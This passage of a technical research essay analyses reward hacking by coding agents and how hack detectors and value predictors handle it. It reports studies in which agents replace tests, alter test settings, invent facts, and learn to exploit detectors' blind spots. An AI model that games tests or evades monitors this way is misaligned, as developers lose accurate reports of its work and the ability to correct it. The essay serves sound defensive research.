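False alarms often fall on failures, which favours marking. Jiang and colleagues tested detectors on 3,040 coding episodes in which the agent could edit the tests and the prompt did not encourage cheating. The detectors flagged 1.5–3.0% of the honest episodes, and almost all of those flagged were failed attempts. In Kezendirane's study, one small monitor flagged 20 of 35 honest failures and 4 of 9 honest successes. On a larger set of episodes, it flagged honest failures only modestly more often than honest successes.

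The more serious risk is that a detector flags honest work because it is unusual. Suppose a new opening, D, corrects an outdated test before fixing the program. Honest work solves 70 of 100 tasks, but the detector wrongly flags half of these successes as test tampering. Marking gives D a label of 0.35, and dropping gives it 0.54 (35 successes in 65 episodes). Either way, the predictor ranks D below careful tests, although D is better by 0.10. Gathering more episodes would not help, because the detector would repeat the same error.

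Gabor and colleagues found smaller examples of this. GPT-5 flagged a legitimate program as a makeshift solution because the program contained an adjustable parameter. In six runs, Google's Gemini CLI wrote a correct program but deleted the test file, apparently to tidy up. A rule that flags any change to the test file would flag all six runs.

They also used held-out tests as a detector, flagging programs that passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. The detector flagged several honest attempts that had missed an edge case or run too slowly. These are false alarms in a study of cheating, but a program that fails a valid test doesn't fully work, so marking it as a failure would make its label more accurate. Dropping it would discard a useful negative example.

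### How accurate current detectors are

Recent studies report detection results ranging from almost perfect to worse than guessing. The studies differ in which hacks they include and what information the detector is given.

Jiang and colleagues used the largest test set, with 40,552 episodes on 315 programming problems that were not in their detectors' training data. An agent took shortcuts in 7,944 of these episodes. Their best low-compute detector combines features of the final files with the agent's internal states, the numbers a language model computes as it writes each word. They compared it with an 8-billion-parameter model that read the files and answered whether the agent had taken a shortcut.

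Bercovich and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to rate how suspicious command-line exploits and 2,352 legitimate episodes looked. They showed it each exploit in three versions: with the agent's full reasoning, with the reasoning rewritten to remove any mention of hacking, and with no reasoning. Kezendirane's main comparison has only 14 attempted hacks and 44 honest episodes. *BenchShield* (2026) tested a language model on 40 episodes from 26 tasks. It gave the model the task, the agent's transcript and the score, but no records from the computer that ran the test.

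The last column of the table applies the inequality above to the running example. It assumes that a detector would do as well on hacks that follow weak tests as it did in its own study.

| Study | Detector | Hacks flagged | Honest episodes flagged | Would marking put A ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Internal states and final files | 99% | 1% | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Prompted 8B model | 68% | 1% | Yes |
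| Jiang and colleagues | Prompted 8B model, editable tests only | 6% | 1% | No |
| Bercovich and colleagues | GPT-5.4, full reasoning | 82% | 5% | Yes |
| Bercovich and colleagues | GPT-5.4, rewritten reasoning | 62% | 5% | Barely |
| Bercovich and colleagues | GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 44% | 5% | No |
| Kezendirane | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 64% (9 of 14) | 2% (1 of 44) | Yes |
| Kezendirane | Llama 3.1 8B | 93% (13 of 14) | 55% (24 of 44) | Yes |
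| *BenchShield* | Language model, transcript only | 35% | 62.5% | No |

Dropping the flagged episodes would leave B ahead in every row.

The 99% figure comes from favourable conditions. Jiang and colleagues trained the detector on 133,009 episodes from the same agent in the same two environments, and most of their prompts told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary". When they removed this encouragement and made the tests read-only, the agent took shortcuts in only 37 of 4,000 episodes. The detectors they retested on these episodes caught 70–87% of the shortcuts and flagged at most 0.4% of honest episodes. They did not retest the combined detector.

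Their detectors also flag failed shortcuts, which do not inflate labels. When the agent could edit the tests, it took shortcuts in 2,478 test episodes, but only 333 of these passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Most of the others failed. Dropping those failures would remove accurate labels from the data, so a developer who drops episodes should apply the detector only to recorded passes.

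Telling a hacked pass from an honest one can be harder, however. Among passing episodes with editable tests, the prompted 8B model scored the hacked episode higher in about 75% of same-problem comparisons (chance is 50%). A detector that used more compute, running the agent's own model over the finished files, did so in 98.5%. These figures are rough because only 17 problems had both hacked and honest passes.

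Bercovich and colleagues' results suggest that a judge relies heavily on agents saying what they are doing. The judge's recall almost halved when it saw only actions and their results. The model in the *BenchShield* test did worse still, with an accuracy of 36% per attempt. Kezendirane reports that *BenchShield*'s own detector, which uses records from the testing infrastructure, reached 96% accuracy. The episodes and judges differ too much for a direct comparison. However, a developer who controls the environment can usually record file changes and grader activity, and should give these records to the detector.

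Simple rules also did well on known hacks. In Kezendirane's study, two rules caught all 14 attempts and flagged one honest failure. This is expected because the rules closely match the definitions used to label the episodes, but they also take almost no compute to run. A language model would be more useful for hacks that nobody has written a rule for. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged none of 30 scripted episodes of this kind, although it usually described the agent's actions correctly.

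*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests a wider range of hacks. Its benchmark, TRACE, has 517 artificial coding conversations that software engineers checked, covering 54 types of hack. GPT-5.2 achieved a "detection rate" of 45% when it judged conversations one at a time and 63% when it compared several. Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision (every episode it flagged was a hack) but very low recall. The paper sometimes describes the 63% figure as the share of hacks detected, but defines it as a macro F1 score. This averages a combined measure of precision and recall over the hacked and honest classes, so it can't be used as r in the formulas above.

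The judges in TRACE were much better at identifying the type of hack when it involved altered tests than when it depended on the purpose of the task. They often excused a hack because the user had accepted the result or because the agent had disclosed its shortcut. They also did better when most conversations in a batch were honest, but for weak tests in the running example, hacks outnumber honest passes 50 to 40.

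The best results for simple prompted judges come from *EvilGenie*, where GPT-4.1 made no known errors on the problems with sound tests. But there were only 12 confirmed hacks among 308 submissions from two agents. The researchers reviewed mainly the submissions that an automatic check had flagged, so they would usually have counted a hack that every check missed as honest work, which can only raise the measured recall.

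Planted loopholes avoid this problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* builds them so that a program can check with certainty whether the agent used one. A developer could plant a few in the data-gathering environment, run the detector on the resulting episodes and count the hacks it misses. To apply the 58% threshold, the developer should count the missed hacks separately for each opening.

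## Why undetected hacks still affect the predictor

A detector with high overall recall can still miss almost every hack of one kind. A value predictor trained on the remaining data then gives high estimates to the actions that lead to those hacks, and an agent rewarded by the predictor learns to take those actions.

### A rare opening with a high label

Suppose the policy sometimes uses another opening, E, in which it changes the settings of the program that runs the tests. E leads to honest solutions 40 times in 100 and to hacks 50 times in 100, the same rates as weak tests (B). But E is much rarer, and the detector is much worse at recognizing the hacks that follow it. The developer marks flagged episodes as failures. For simplicity, suppose the detector never flags an honest episode.

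| Opening | Episodes | Solved honestly | Passed only by a hack | Hacks flagged | Label after marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: weak tests | 1,900 | 760 | 950 | 893 (94%) | 0.43 |
| E: changed test settings | 100 | 40 | 50 | 7 (14%) | 0.83 |

The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 hacks, so its overall recall is 90%. But E gets a label of 0.83, so the predictor rates it above every other opening. If the detector missed the same share of hacks after B and E, each would get a label of 0.45, below the 0.60 for careful tests (A). Dropping the flagged episodes would make the problem worse, with labels of 0.81 for B and 0.89 for E.

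Overall recall weights each opening by the share of hacks it supplies, so a detector could reach 90% overall while missing every hack after an opening that supplies a tenth of them. The formula for marking, V + (1 − r)U, uses only each opening's own recall, r. If V is 0.40 and U is 0.50 for an opening, its label stays below 0.60 only if the detector flags more than 60% of the hacks after that opening, however rare the opening is.

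Rarity doesn't make the labels noisy enough to offer much protection either. With 100 episodes, the standard error of E's label is about 0.04, far smaller than its lead of 0.23 over A. A crude predictor might be safer here than a good one, because if it could not distinguish B from E, it would give both their average of 0.45 and still rank A higher.

Real detectors catch some kinds of hack much less reliably than others. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. The best two classified about 93% of the examples correctly. Four of the models were right 98–100% of the time when the hack rewrote the code that computes the reward. The same four were right only 54–72% of the time when the hack interfered with the test environment, for instance by changing a timeout. That category had at most 43 examples,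 so its figures are rough.

Those four models' recall was also 25–28 percentage points lower on two datasets of multi-step episodes with tools than on the other datasets. The cause is unclear because the datasets also differ in tasks, length and labelling. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest detector overall, showed the opposite pattern, classifying 58% of the reward-code examples and 79% of the environment examples correctly. This suggests that two detectors can be weak on different kinds of examples.

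### Refitting the predictor on the agent's new episodes

An agent trained on the labels above earns 0.83 for E, 0.60 for A and 0.43 for B, so it moves to E. Developers may then want to refit the predictor, because its labels describe the policy that gathered the old data and not the agent as it now behaves. If the agent gathers the new episodes and w is the share of hacks that follow E, with B supplying the rest, the detector's overall recall is

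0.94(1 − w) + 0.14w

The detector catches 90% of hacks when E supplies 5% of them, 54% when E supplies half, and 14% when E supplies all of them. The detector does not change, but the agent comes to produce mostly hacks that the detector misses.

The new episodes do not correct E's label, which stays at 0.83. The crude predictor also loses its protection once E accounts for more than about 43% of the episodes that open with either B or E, because the average label of those episodes then exceeds 0.60.

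Hacks make up half of the episodes both in the first batch and after the agent has moved to E. The detector flags 45% of the episodes that open with B or E in the first batch, but only 7% after the move. A developer who tracks hacking by counting flags would think the problem had nearly gone away.

Running hidden tests on a sample of unflagged passes would expose the problem, provided the developer samples each opening separately. After E, 43 of the 83 unflagged passes are hacks, so ten checks would almost certainly find one. But in the whole first batch, only 100 of the 900 unflagged passes are hacks, and most of those follow B.

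### Random errors and errors that an agent can learn

Gupta and Joshi call a grader's error random if it is independent of the task and the response, once we know whether the response is correct. An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format. An agent can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. The same distinction applies to detectors, so if the detector missed a random 10% of hacks, switching from B to E would not help the agent.

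Systematic errors can become more frequent during training, while random errors occur at a constant rate. Egashira and colleagues saw this in a grader that accepted wrong answers if they were close enough to the right one. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every attempt earned full reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

Wong and colleagues made the same comparison with detectors, again while training policies. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning in three environments, with ten random seeds per setting. In the coding environment, the model could replace the function that tests its program. In a medical chat environment, it earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, the model wrote short biographies scored with double weight on the number of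 facts, and it learned to invent facts. Hacking emerged in all three environments without prompts or fine-tuning that encouraged it.

In the coding environment, the researchers used two real detectors: a language model that judged each response, and a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the agent's internal states. In tests before training, the language model judged 86% of responses correctly and the probe 76%. The researchers also simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true verdicts until the accuracy was 90%, 70% or 50%.

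The simulated detectors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real detectors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and preserving the model's ability to solve problems. Most runs with the real detectors still ended in hacking, and the models learned to exploit the detectors' systematic errors.

The reward arithmetic shows why random errors at the 90% level are tolerable. A response earned 0.5 points if its program compiled and another 3 if it passed, and it lost 3 if the detector flagged it. A hack therefore earned

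3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and drew a false alarm 10% of the time, so it earned

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

By the same calculation, hacking yields more reward than not hacking once a detector's accuracy falls below about 83%. A real detector can start above that threshold and still fall below it on the particular hacks the agent comes to use.

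In the biography environment, a probe that flagged 68% of hacks in data prepared beforehand flagged only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training. In the original example with only A and B, a drop of that size would cross the 58% threshold for marking and put weak tests ahead again.

Adding a second detector may help less than the different blind spots in *RH-Detect* suggest. In three of the coding runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. On the same responses, the accuracy of three other judges that played no part in the training fell by 30–34%. More capable judges tended to be more robust. Four judges performed similarly before training, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained with the less capable Qwen3 235B.

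In all these experiments, the detector's verdict went straight into the agent's reward. With a value predictor, the detector affects the agent less directly. A policy that has never trained against the detector has had no incentive to find its errors, so the only hacks in the first batch of data are those the detector happens to miss. The incentive begins when an agent trains on the predictor's estimates. The predictor may then make the errors easier to find, because it rewards the setup action immediately, before the hack is complete. No published experiment seems to have measured this.

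### Penalizing or dropping flagged responses

In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues also compared ways of using a detector's flags. *Penalizing* a flagged response subtracts points from its reward. *Dropping* it leaves it out of the policy update, so the model learns neither to repeat it nor to avoid it.

Penalties that were too small or too rare did not stop hacking. Larger ones suppressed it better but could also outweigh the reward for correct programs. In the most severe setting, where the penalty grew with the detector's suspicion score and could reach twice the reward for a correct program, 40% of runs ended with a model that wrote only incorrect programs.

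Dropping gave the models less opportunity to learn a probe's errors, though hacking still emerged in some runs. With judges, dropping had no advantage.

Another result, probably the most relevant to filtered training data, involves no detector errors. The researchers used true labels to drop every hack, yet hacking still took over in four of ten runs. They had counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its program was wrong. Responses that replaced the tests but contained a correct program therefore stayed in the data with full reward, and the model never received a penalty for the hacks that were dropped.

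Dropping hacks without error would leave the same gap in a value predictor's data. For these coding responses, the data would include replaced tests followed by correct programs, but not replaced tests followed by wrong programs, which marking would have kept as failures.

Detectors worked well in some settings. In the medical environment, a lower flagging threshold, easier problems and other design changes reduced hacking to the rate of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the best design with a judge suppressed hacking completely, while the best design with a probe lowered it by only about 9 percentage points. Even without a detector, easier problems cut the share of coding runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%, and doubling the length of training did not bring it back up.

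### A small share of hacked examples

Filtering may leave a few hacks in the data. *Countdown-Code* tested whether so few can still have much effect on a policy. In its tasks, a model must combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes its expression in one file, and a second file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can also pass by replacing the check or changing the target.

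The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed, which is a common way to filter such data. Fewer than 200 of these, about 1.2%, were hacks. Because this filter keeps every solution that passes, its recall on hacks that pass is zero.

The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models to imitate these solutions and trained them by reinforcement learning with the loophole still open. Only two of eight models had learned to hack without the imitation step. The others still hardly ever hacked right after it, but some began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Two of these, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, hacked more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation.

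The examples seem to have taught a specific exploit as well as a tendency to hack. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always replaced the check, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target instead.

Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B hacked less than 20% of the time. To test whether small models had seen too few hacks, the researchers built training sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama 3.2 3B eventually hacked about 80% of the time with all three sets, though it started later with the 5% set. Two small Qwen models levelled off at about 19% and 40% with the 5% set, and at 45–52% with the others. The small models therefore resisted hacking at least partly because they had seen too few examples of it.

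Egashira and colleagues found that rare, harmful triggers tend to disappear during training. In these results, the resistant models fit that pattern, but a rare hack became the dominant behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B.

Better filtering prevented the problem. The researchers used the true scores to remove every hack from the examples, then repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried. This model had not learned to hack without the imitation step either, so the clean filter only had to keep the examples from introducing the tendency, not remove an existing one.

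The 1.2% figure cannot serve as a threshold for a value predictor, because a value predictor does not imitate its examples. In *Countdown-Code*, a solution that successfully replaces the check passes regardless of the expression it contains, so its label would be close to 1 no matter how rare such solutions were. On average, that label would be only slightly higher than the label for honest work, because o4-mini solved roughly 96% of its attempts honestly. The gap would be much larger on the problems that o4-mini could not solve, or with data from a weaker policy.

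### When every label is correct

Even if a filter removes every hack, the text of the honest episodes may still contain traces of hacking. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on coding examples that contained no hacks, and it then hacked more often.

Each problem came with several test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. The researchers first instructed the model to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases, and it did so 28% of the time. They sampled ten attempts per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model to remove remaining hacks. They also inspected the examples by hand and removed two or three hacks the language model had missed, which left 146 examples.

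The researchers then trained the model on these examples without the instruction that had encouraged hacking. It hacked more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When they kept the instruction in the training prompt, hacking fell, as expected after training on honest answers.

The reasoning that preceded the answers probably explains the effect. It mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one of them was wrong in 20%. With the instruction removed, the model was learning to think about the tests this way unprompted. But the researchers did not train on the answers alone, so they have not isolated the reasoning as the cause.

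The effect also depended on the model. Training on the same examples without the instruction increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often before training. But in every model, leaving out the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it in. The researchers confirmed the effect only on these problems and a multiple-choice version of them, and they did not think it explained why leading models hack.

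*Subliminal learning* is a stranger form of the same problem, because the text has no visible connection to the trait it passes on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025). The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they later ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

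Nief and colleagues found that in open models the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The student also needed to see the same background prompt in testing as in training. In one setting, a Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% when the prompts matched, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the prompt for testing. Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same limits apply to the GPT models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. These experiments tested a taste for an animal, so they are weak evidence that a tendency to hack would spread in the same way.

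Both findings concern leakage through text rather than through labels. Leakage through labels follows from arithmetic, because missed hacks inflate the labels and any predictor that fits those labels accurately will predict values that are too high. Leakage through text can occur even when every label is right, but so far researchers have shown it only in policies, which learn to reproduce the text. A value predictor takes the text as input and learns to output a number, so correct labels should limit what it picks up from the text. The risk is more direct if the developer also fine-tunes the agent on the filtered episodes.

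Dropping hacks from the training data could still lead the predictor to overvalue reasoning that tends to come before a hack. In the GPT-4o-mini data, reasoning about special cases remained only where an honest answer followed. If a predictor receives the agent's reasoning as part of the state and trains on such episodes, with each honest solution correctly labelled a success, its data will show this reasoning followed by success and never by a hack marked as a failure. It could then learn to rate the reasoning itself highly. A developer could test for this by training one predictor on the honest episodes alone and another on the same episodes plus the hacks marked as failures, then comparing how they rate the reasoning that tends to come before a hack.

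## Using the predictor where the loopholes still exist

Developers usually want to use a finished value predictor in the original environment, with its loopholes open, because that is where they train the agent. Even if the predictor learned the right values, 0.60 for careful tests (A) and 0.40 for weak tests (B), it can still give wrong estimates there because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases it was trained on and the cases it is used on.

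### What changes between training and use

With the loophole open again, the pass rate after weak tests rises from 40% back to 90%, although the programs are no better. The clean predictor still outputs 0.40, the intended value. But a developer who checks it against live scores will find it 0.50 too low for B and almost exactly right for A. Refitting the predictor to close that gap would bring the exploit back, so the developer needs to check it against a score that the loophole can't inflate.

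An open loophole can also produce observations that the patched copy never contains, like the absent supervisor in the experiments by Opryshko and colleagues.

The agent's own learning causes another shift, because as its policy changes, it reaches states that the data-gathering policy rarely or never reached. Opryshko and colleagues tested a mild version of this shift by removing two walls from the Absent Supervisor grid world after pretraining, which opened a new path around the forbidden cell. Their agent learned to avoid the cell, but the gate that screens its experience rejected hacks less reliably than before.

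If the agent is also more capable than the policy that gathered the data, the labels can be wrong even for familiar states and actions. For example, the restructuring opening (C) was labeled 0.30 using a trusted policy's episodes, but the correct value for a strong agent was 0.80. More episodes from the same policy would only confirm the 0.30. The difference in ability does help when the weaker policy tried a hack and failed. That failure stays in the data, so a frozen predictor keeps its low estimate for the setup action even when a stronger agent could complete the hack.

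### Setup actions that nobody tried

A predictor's training data contains evidence against a setup action only if the policy that gathered the data tried the action and it did not increase reward. In the running example, about 24 patched episodes that open with weak tests are enough to separate a pass rate of 0.40 from one of 0.60 by two standard errors.

If the policy never writes weak tests, B has no label, and the predictor has to estimate B's value from similar episodes. If episodes with tests usually went well, the estimate could be close to 0.60. The same could happen in Camera Dropbox, where the hole is on the bottom row, so pushing a box down to that row is normally progress. A predictor trained without examples of a blocked camera may give a high value to the push that blocks it.

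Counting setup actions in the data is a better way to tell these situations apart than looking for hacks, because neither situation has any hacks. A cautious policy may have produced clean episodes by avoiding setup actions. When the developer knows of a setup action, the simplest fix is to start some patched episodes just after it and let the policy finish them. If a hack takes several steps, low estimates for any one necessary step should be enough to stop an agent that optimizes one step at a time.

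### How large the error can get

A short derivation shows how much damage a rare action can do. Let p(x) be the share of the training data with state and action x, q(x) the share of such cases in use, and e(x) the predictor's error on them. Let w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which is how many times more common the case is in use than in training. Then

Σ q|e| = Σ p·w·|e| ≤ √(Σ p·w²) × √(Σ p·e²)

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last factor is the root-mean-square error over the training distribution. The average of w over the training data is 1, so Σ p·w² equals 1 + χ², where χ² (chi-squared) is the average of (w − 1)² over the same data. This gives

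average absolute error in use ≤ √(1 + χ²) × root-mean-square training error

When the two distributions are identical, χ² is 0.

Suppose weak tests leave a loophole open in 1 in 1,000 training cases and 1 in 2 cases in use. Then w is 500 for these cases (B) and about 0.5 for everything else, so 1 + χ² is about 250, and its square root is 15.8. A training error of 0.02 therefore permits an average error of up to 0.32 in use. It gets that high when nearly all of the error falls on B. The error on B is then √(0.02² / 0.001), or 0.63, and B makes up half of the cases in use.

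B needs an overestimate of only 0.20 to tie with A. If instead 1 in 100 training cases opened with weak tests, the same overall training error would allow an error of at most 0.20 on B. This bound is the worst case, and the real error on B might be tiny. The overall training error cannot show how large it is, but measuring the error separately for each opening, on episodes held back from training, would show this.

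If B is missing from the training data, w is infinite and the bound gives no protection. The bound also doesn't cover a difference in ability, which adds a separate term equal to the average gap between what the agent and the data-gathering policy can achieve. For C that gap is 0.50, however small the training error.

### Why the agent finds the overestimates

An agent in training favours whatever has the highest estimate, so it is likely to push the predictor's error towards the worst case. Suppose it chooses between ten familiar actions, each worth 0.60 with a typical error of 0.02, and ten unfamiliar ones, each worth 0.40 with a typical error of 0.20. If the errors are random, the highest estimate will be about 0.63 among the familiar actions and about 0.71 among the unfamiliar ones. The agent will pick an unfamiliar action roughly three times in four, although each is worth 0.20 less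 and the predictor is right on average about both groups.

Bidders call this the winner's curse, because the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item most. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied it in best-of-n selection, where a language model writes n answers and the one a reward model scores highest is chosen. In their toy example, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true reward rises with the score up to about 0.92, then drops to zero. By their formula, the average true reward of the chosen answer is 0.19 of the maximum with one answer, 0.68 with 12, 0.32 with 80 and 0.03 with 1,000. Its average score keeps rising, from 0.50 with one answer to 0.999 with 1,000.

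They then tested trained reward models. A larger reward model stood in for the true reward, and small models learned to imitate its preferences from datasets of 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some clean and some with 25% label noise. Each small model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Hacking, where the true reward fell while the score kept rising, was more pronounced with noisy labels and more apparent with smaller datasets. Larger datasets were not necessarily safe, because the researchers suggest that with more data the errors may surface early, so that the true reward declines from the start instead of rising first.

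These are reward models for whole answers, not value predictors, but a predictor fitted to a few episodes, some mislabeled by a grader or detector, has both weaknesses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also proves that the loss can be nearly as large as the bound above allows. Choosing the best of N answers makes no answer more than N times as likely as before, so 1 + χ² is at most N, and the bound permits an error of √N × ε, where ε is the reward model's error. The paper constructs a case in which the loss is at least a constant times √N × ε, up to a ceiling.

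Khalaf and colleagues' remedy is to optimize less. Their method picks among the n answers at random, favouring high scores to an adjustable degree, instead of always taking the top answer. In a synthetic test where the scores were misleading only for the top 5% of answers, the best setting raised the true reward by 10% over always taking the top answer once n reached about 50. But finding that setting requires a sample of true rewards. For a coding agent, a developer could run hidden tests at intervals during training and stop when the score on those tests peaks.

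### Staying near a trusted policy

A developer can keep χ² small by penalizing the agent for straying from a trusted policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) works out how strong the penalty should be. It defines a *proxy* as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits, and reward hacking as optimizing the proxy but ending up with less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive normally. An agent that maximized average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, which kept traffic on the motorway moving freely but left the drivers on the ramps stuck.

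Their Theorem 5.1 guarantees that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy. Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations, and χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. The penalty term arises in the same way as the bound on prediction error. The part of the proxy that is unrelated to the true reward has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and changing how often the agent visits each state and action can raise the average of that part by at most √χ² times this standard deviation.

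Suppose r is 0.8 and the agent has raised the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward has risen by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8, or 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen. The theorem also requires that the agent never do anything the base policy never does, so it doesn't cover setup actions that the base policy never tries.

If a value predictor's estimate is treated as the proxy and the intended value as the true reward, the result supports a different penalty from the usual one. Developers who train chatbots normally penalize differences between the trained and base policies' choices at each step, but small differences can add up. An agent with a 1% chance of departing from the base policy at each step will do so at least once in 39% of 50-step episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare the states and actions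 that the policies visit. They also prefer χ² to the usual KL divergence because it is more sensitive to rare cases. An action that becomes 500 times as common is weighted by about 500 in χ² and about 6 in KL.

The table shows the true reward in four of their tasks, where higher is better. Each figure is a median over five runs.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy with χ² penalty on visits | Trained on the true reward |
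|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all four tasks. It recovered about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic control and insulin dosing, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These figures use the best penalty weight for each task, which a developer could not identify without seeing the true reward. However, χ² penalties also did well over a fairly wide range of weights.

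### When no penalty weight works

A distance penalty lowers the scores of a hack and an improvement equally if they are equally far from the trusted policy. Opryshko and colleagues tested how often this matters in their four grid worlds. Without training on the penalty, they checked whether it ranked three finished policies correctly: the cautious Frozen policy, the ideal Oracle, and *Hacking*, the ordinary learner. They scored each policy as J − λD, where J is its recorded return, D is its distance from Frozen, and λ is the penalty weight.

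Oracle beats Frozen only if

λ < (J_Oracle − J_Frozen) / D_Oracle

When Hacking is farther from Frozen than Oracle is, Oracle beats Hacking only if

λ > (J_Hacking − J_Oracle) / (D_Hacking − D_Oracle)

Suppose the returns are 10 for Frozen, 20 for Oracle and 40 for Hacking, and the distances are 2 for Oracle and 3 for Hacking. No weight would work, because it would have to be both below 5 and above 20. If Hacking were at a distance of 10, any weight between 2.5 and 5 would work.

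The researchers derived policies from the learned value functions in two ways. *Soft* policies favour actions with higher estimated values, and *ε-greedy* policies take the action with the highest estimated value except 5% of the time, when they choose at random. The table gives the share of ten seeds in which at least one weight ranked Oracle first.

| Policies and distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
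|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In nine of the 16 combinations, no seed had a workable weight. A developer would also need one weight that works across seeds, which this test did not require. But the test included only three policies, and an agent trained with the penalty might have learned a safe policy between Frozen and Oracle. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees only performance no worse than the base policy's, so these results don't contradict it.

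The penalty had to counteract the full reward for hacking here because J included it. A predictor trained on clean data might estimate Hacking's return at 15 instead of 40. In the example above, any positive weight below 5 would then rank Oracle first. Clean data and a penalty therefore complement each other, because with clean data the penalty only has to outweigh the predictor's errors.

### A learned approval model with the loophole open

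Heath's March 2026 pilot comes closest to a direct test, because it trained agents on learned approval in Camera Dropbox with the camera hack still available. Heath fitted two simple classifiers to sampled episodes. One predicted the probability that an episode would end in the intended behaviour, and the other predicted the probability that it would end in a hack. The approval for an action was the first probability minus the second. This setting is more favourable than most, because the second classifier needs episodes correctly labelled as hacks, which most developers don't have.

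In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended thing in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% for the agent trained on perfect approval. The best run's agent had an average true return of −0.363. An agent that delivered one box in 12% of episodes and wandered until the time limit in the rest would get a similar return, about −0.33, so the best run's agent mostly failed at the task.

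That run lasted only 1,536 training steps, or about 31 full-length episodes if each step is one move on the board. An agent that has barely learned to push a box into a hole has had little chance to discover that it can block a camera first, and Heath acknowledges that this may partly explain the lack of hacking. The high hacking rate for ordinary reinforcement learning comes from the original runs of about a million steps, so the comparison is not fair. Most configurations also had only one random seed. The result is compatible with both a safe approval model and one that would reward the hack as soon as the agent found it. Runs of a million steps with several seeds could distinguish the two.

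### Reweighting the training data

*Importance weighting* refits the predictor with more weight on the training cases that the agent now meets often. The right weight for each case is the ratio w from the bound, because the average loss in use equals the average of w × loss over the training data.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied this to reward models for summaries and chatbots. They argue that shift does lasting harm because a reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere. It fits best where its data are concentrated, and more data from the same source won't change that. They periodically paused training, reweighted the original comparisons to match the agent's current behaviour, and refitted the reward model without collecting new labels. They also changed the distance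 penalty to keep the agent near its most recent policy instead of its original one.

For a small summarizing model, a stronger reward model rated the agent's summaries above the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, up from 62.9% with standard training. However, much of the gain may not come from the weights. In a separate single-seed comparison, standard training scored 59.6%, moving the penalty alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The researchers also raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep them stable, which flattens a ratio of 500 to 1.006.

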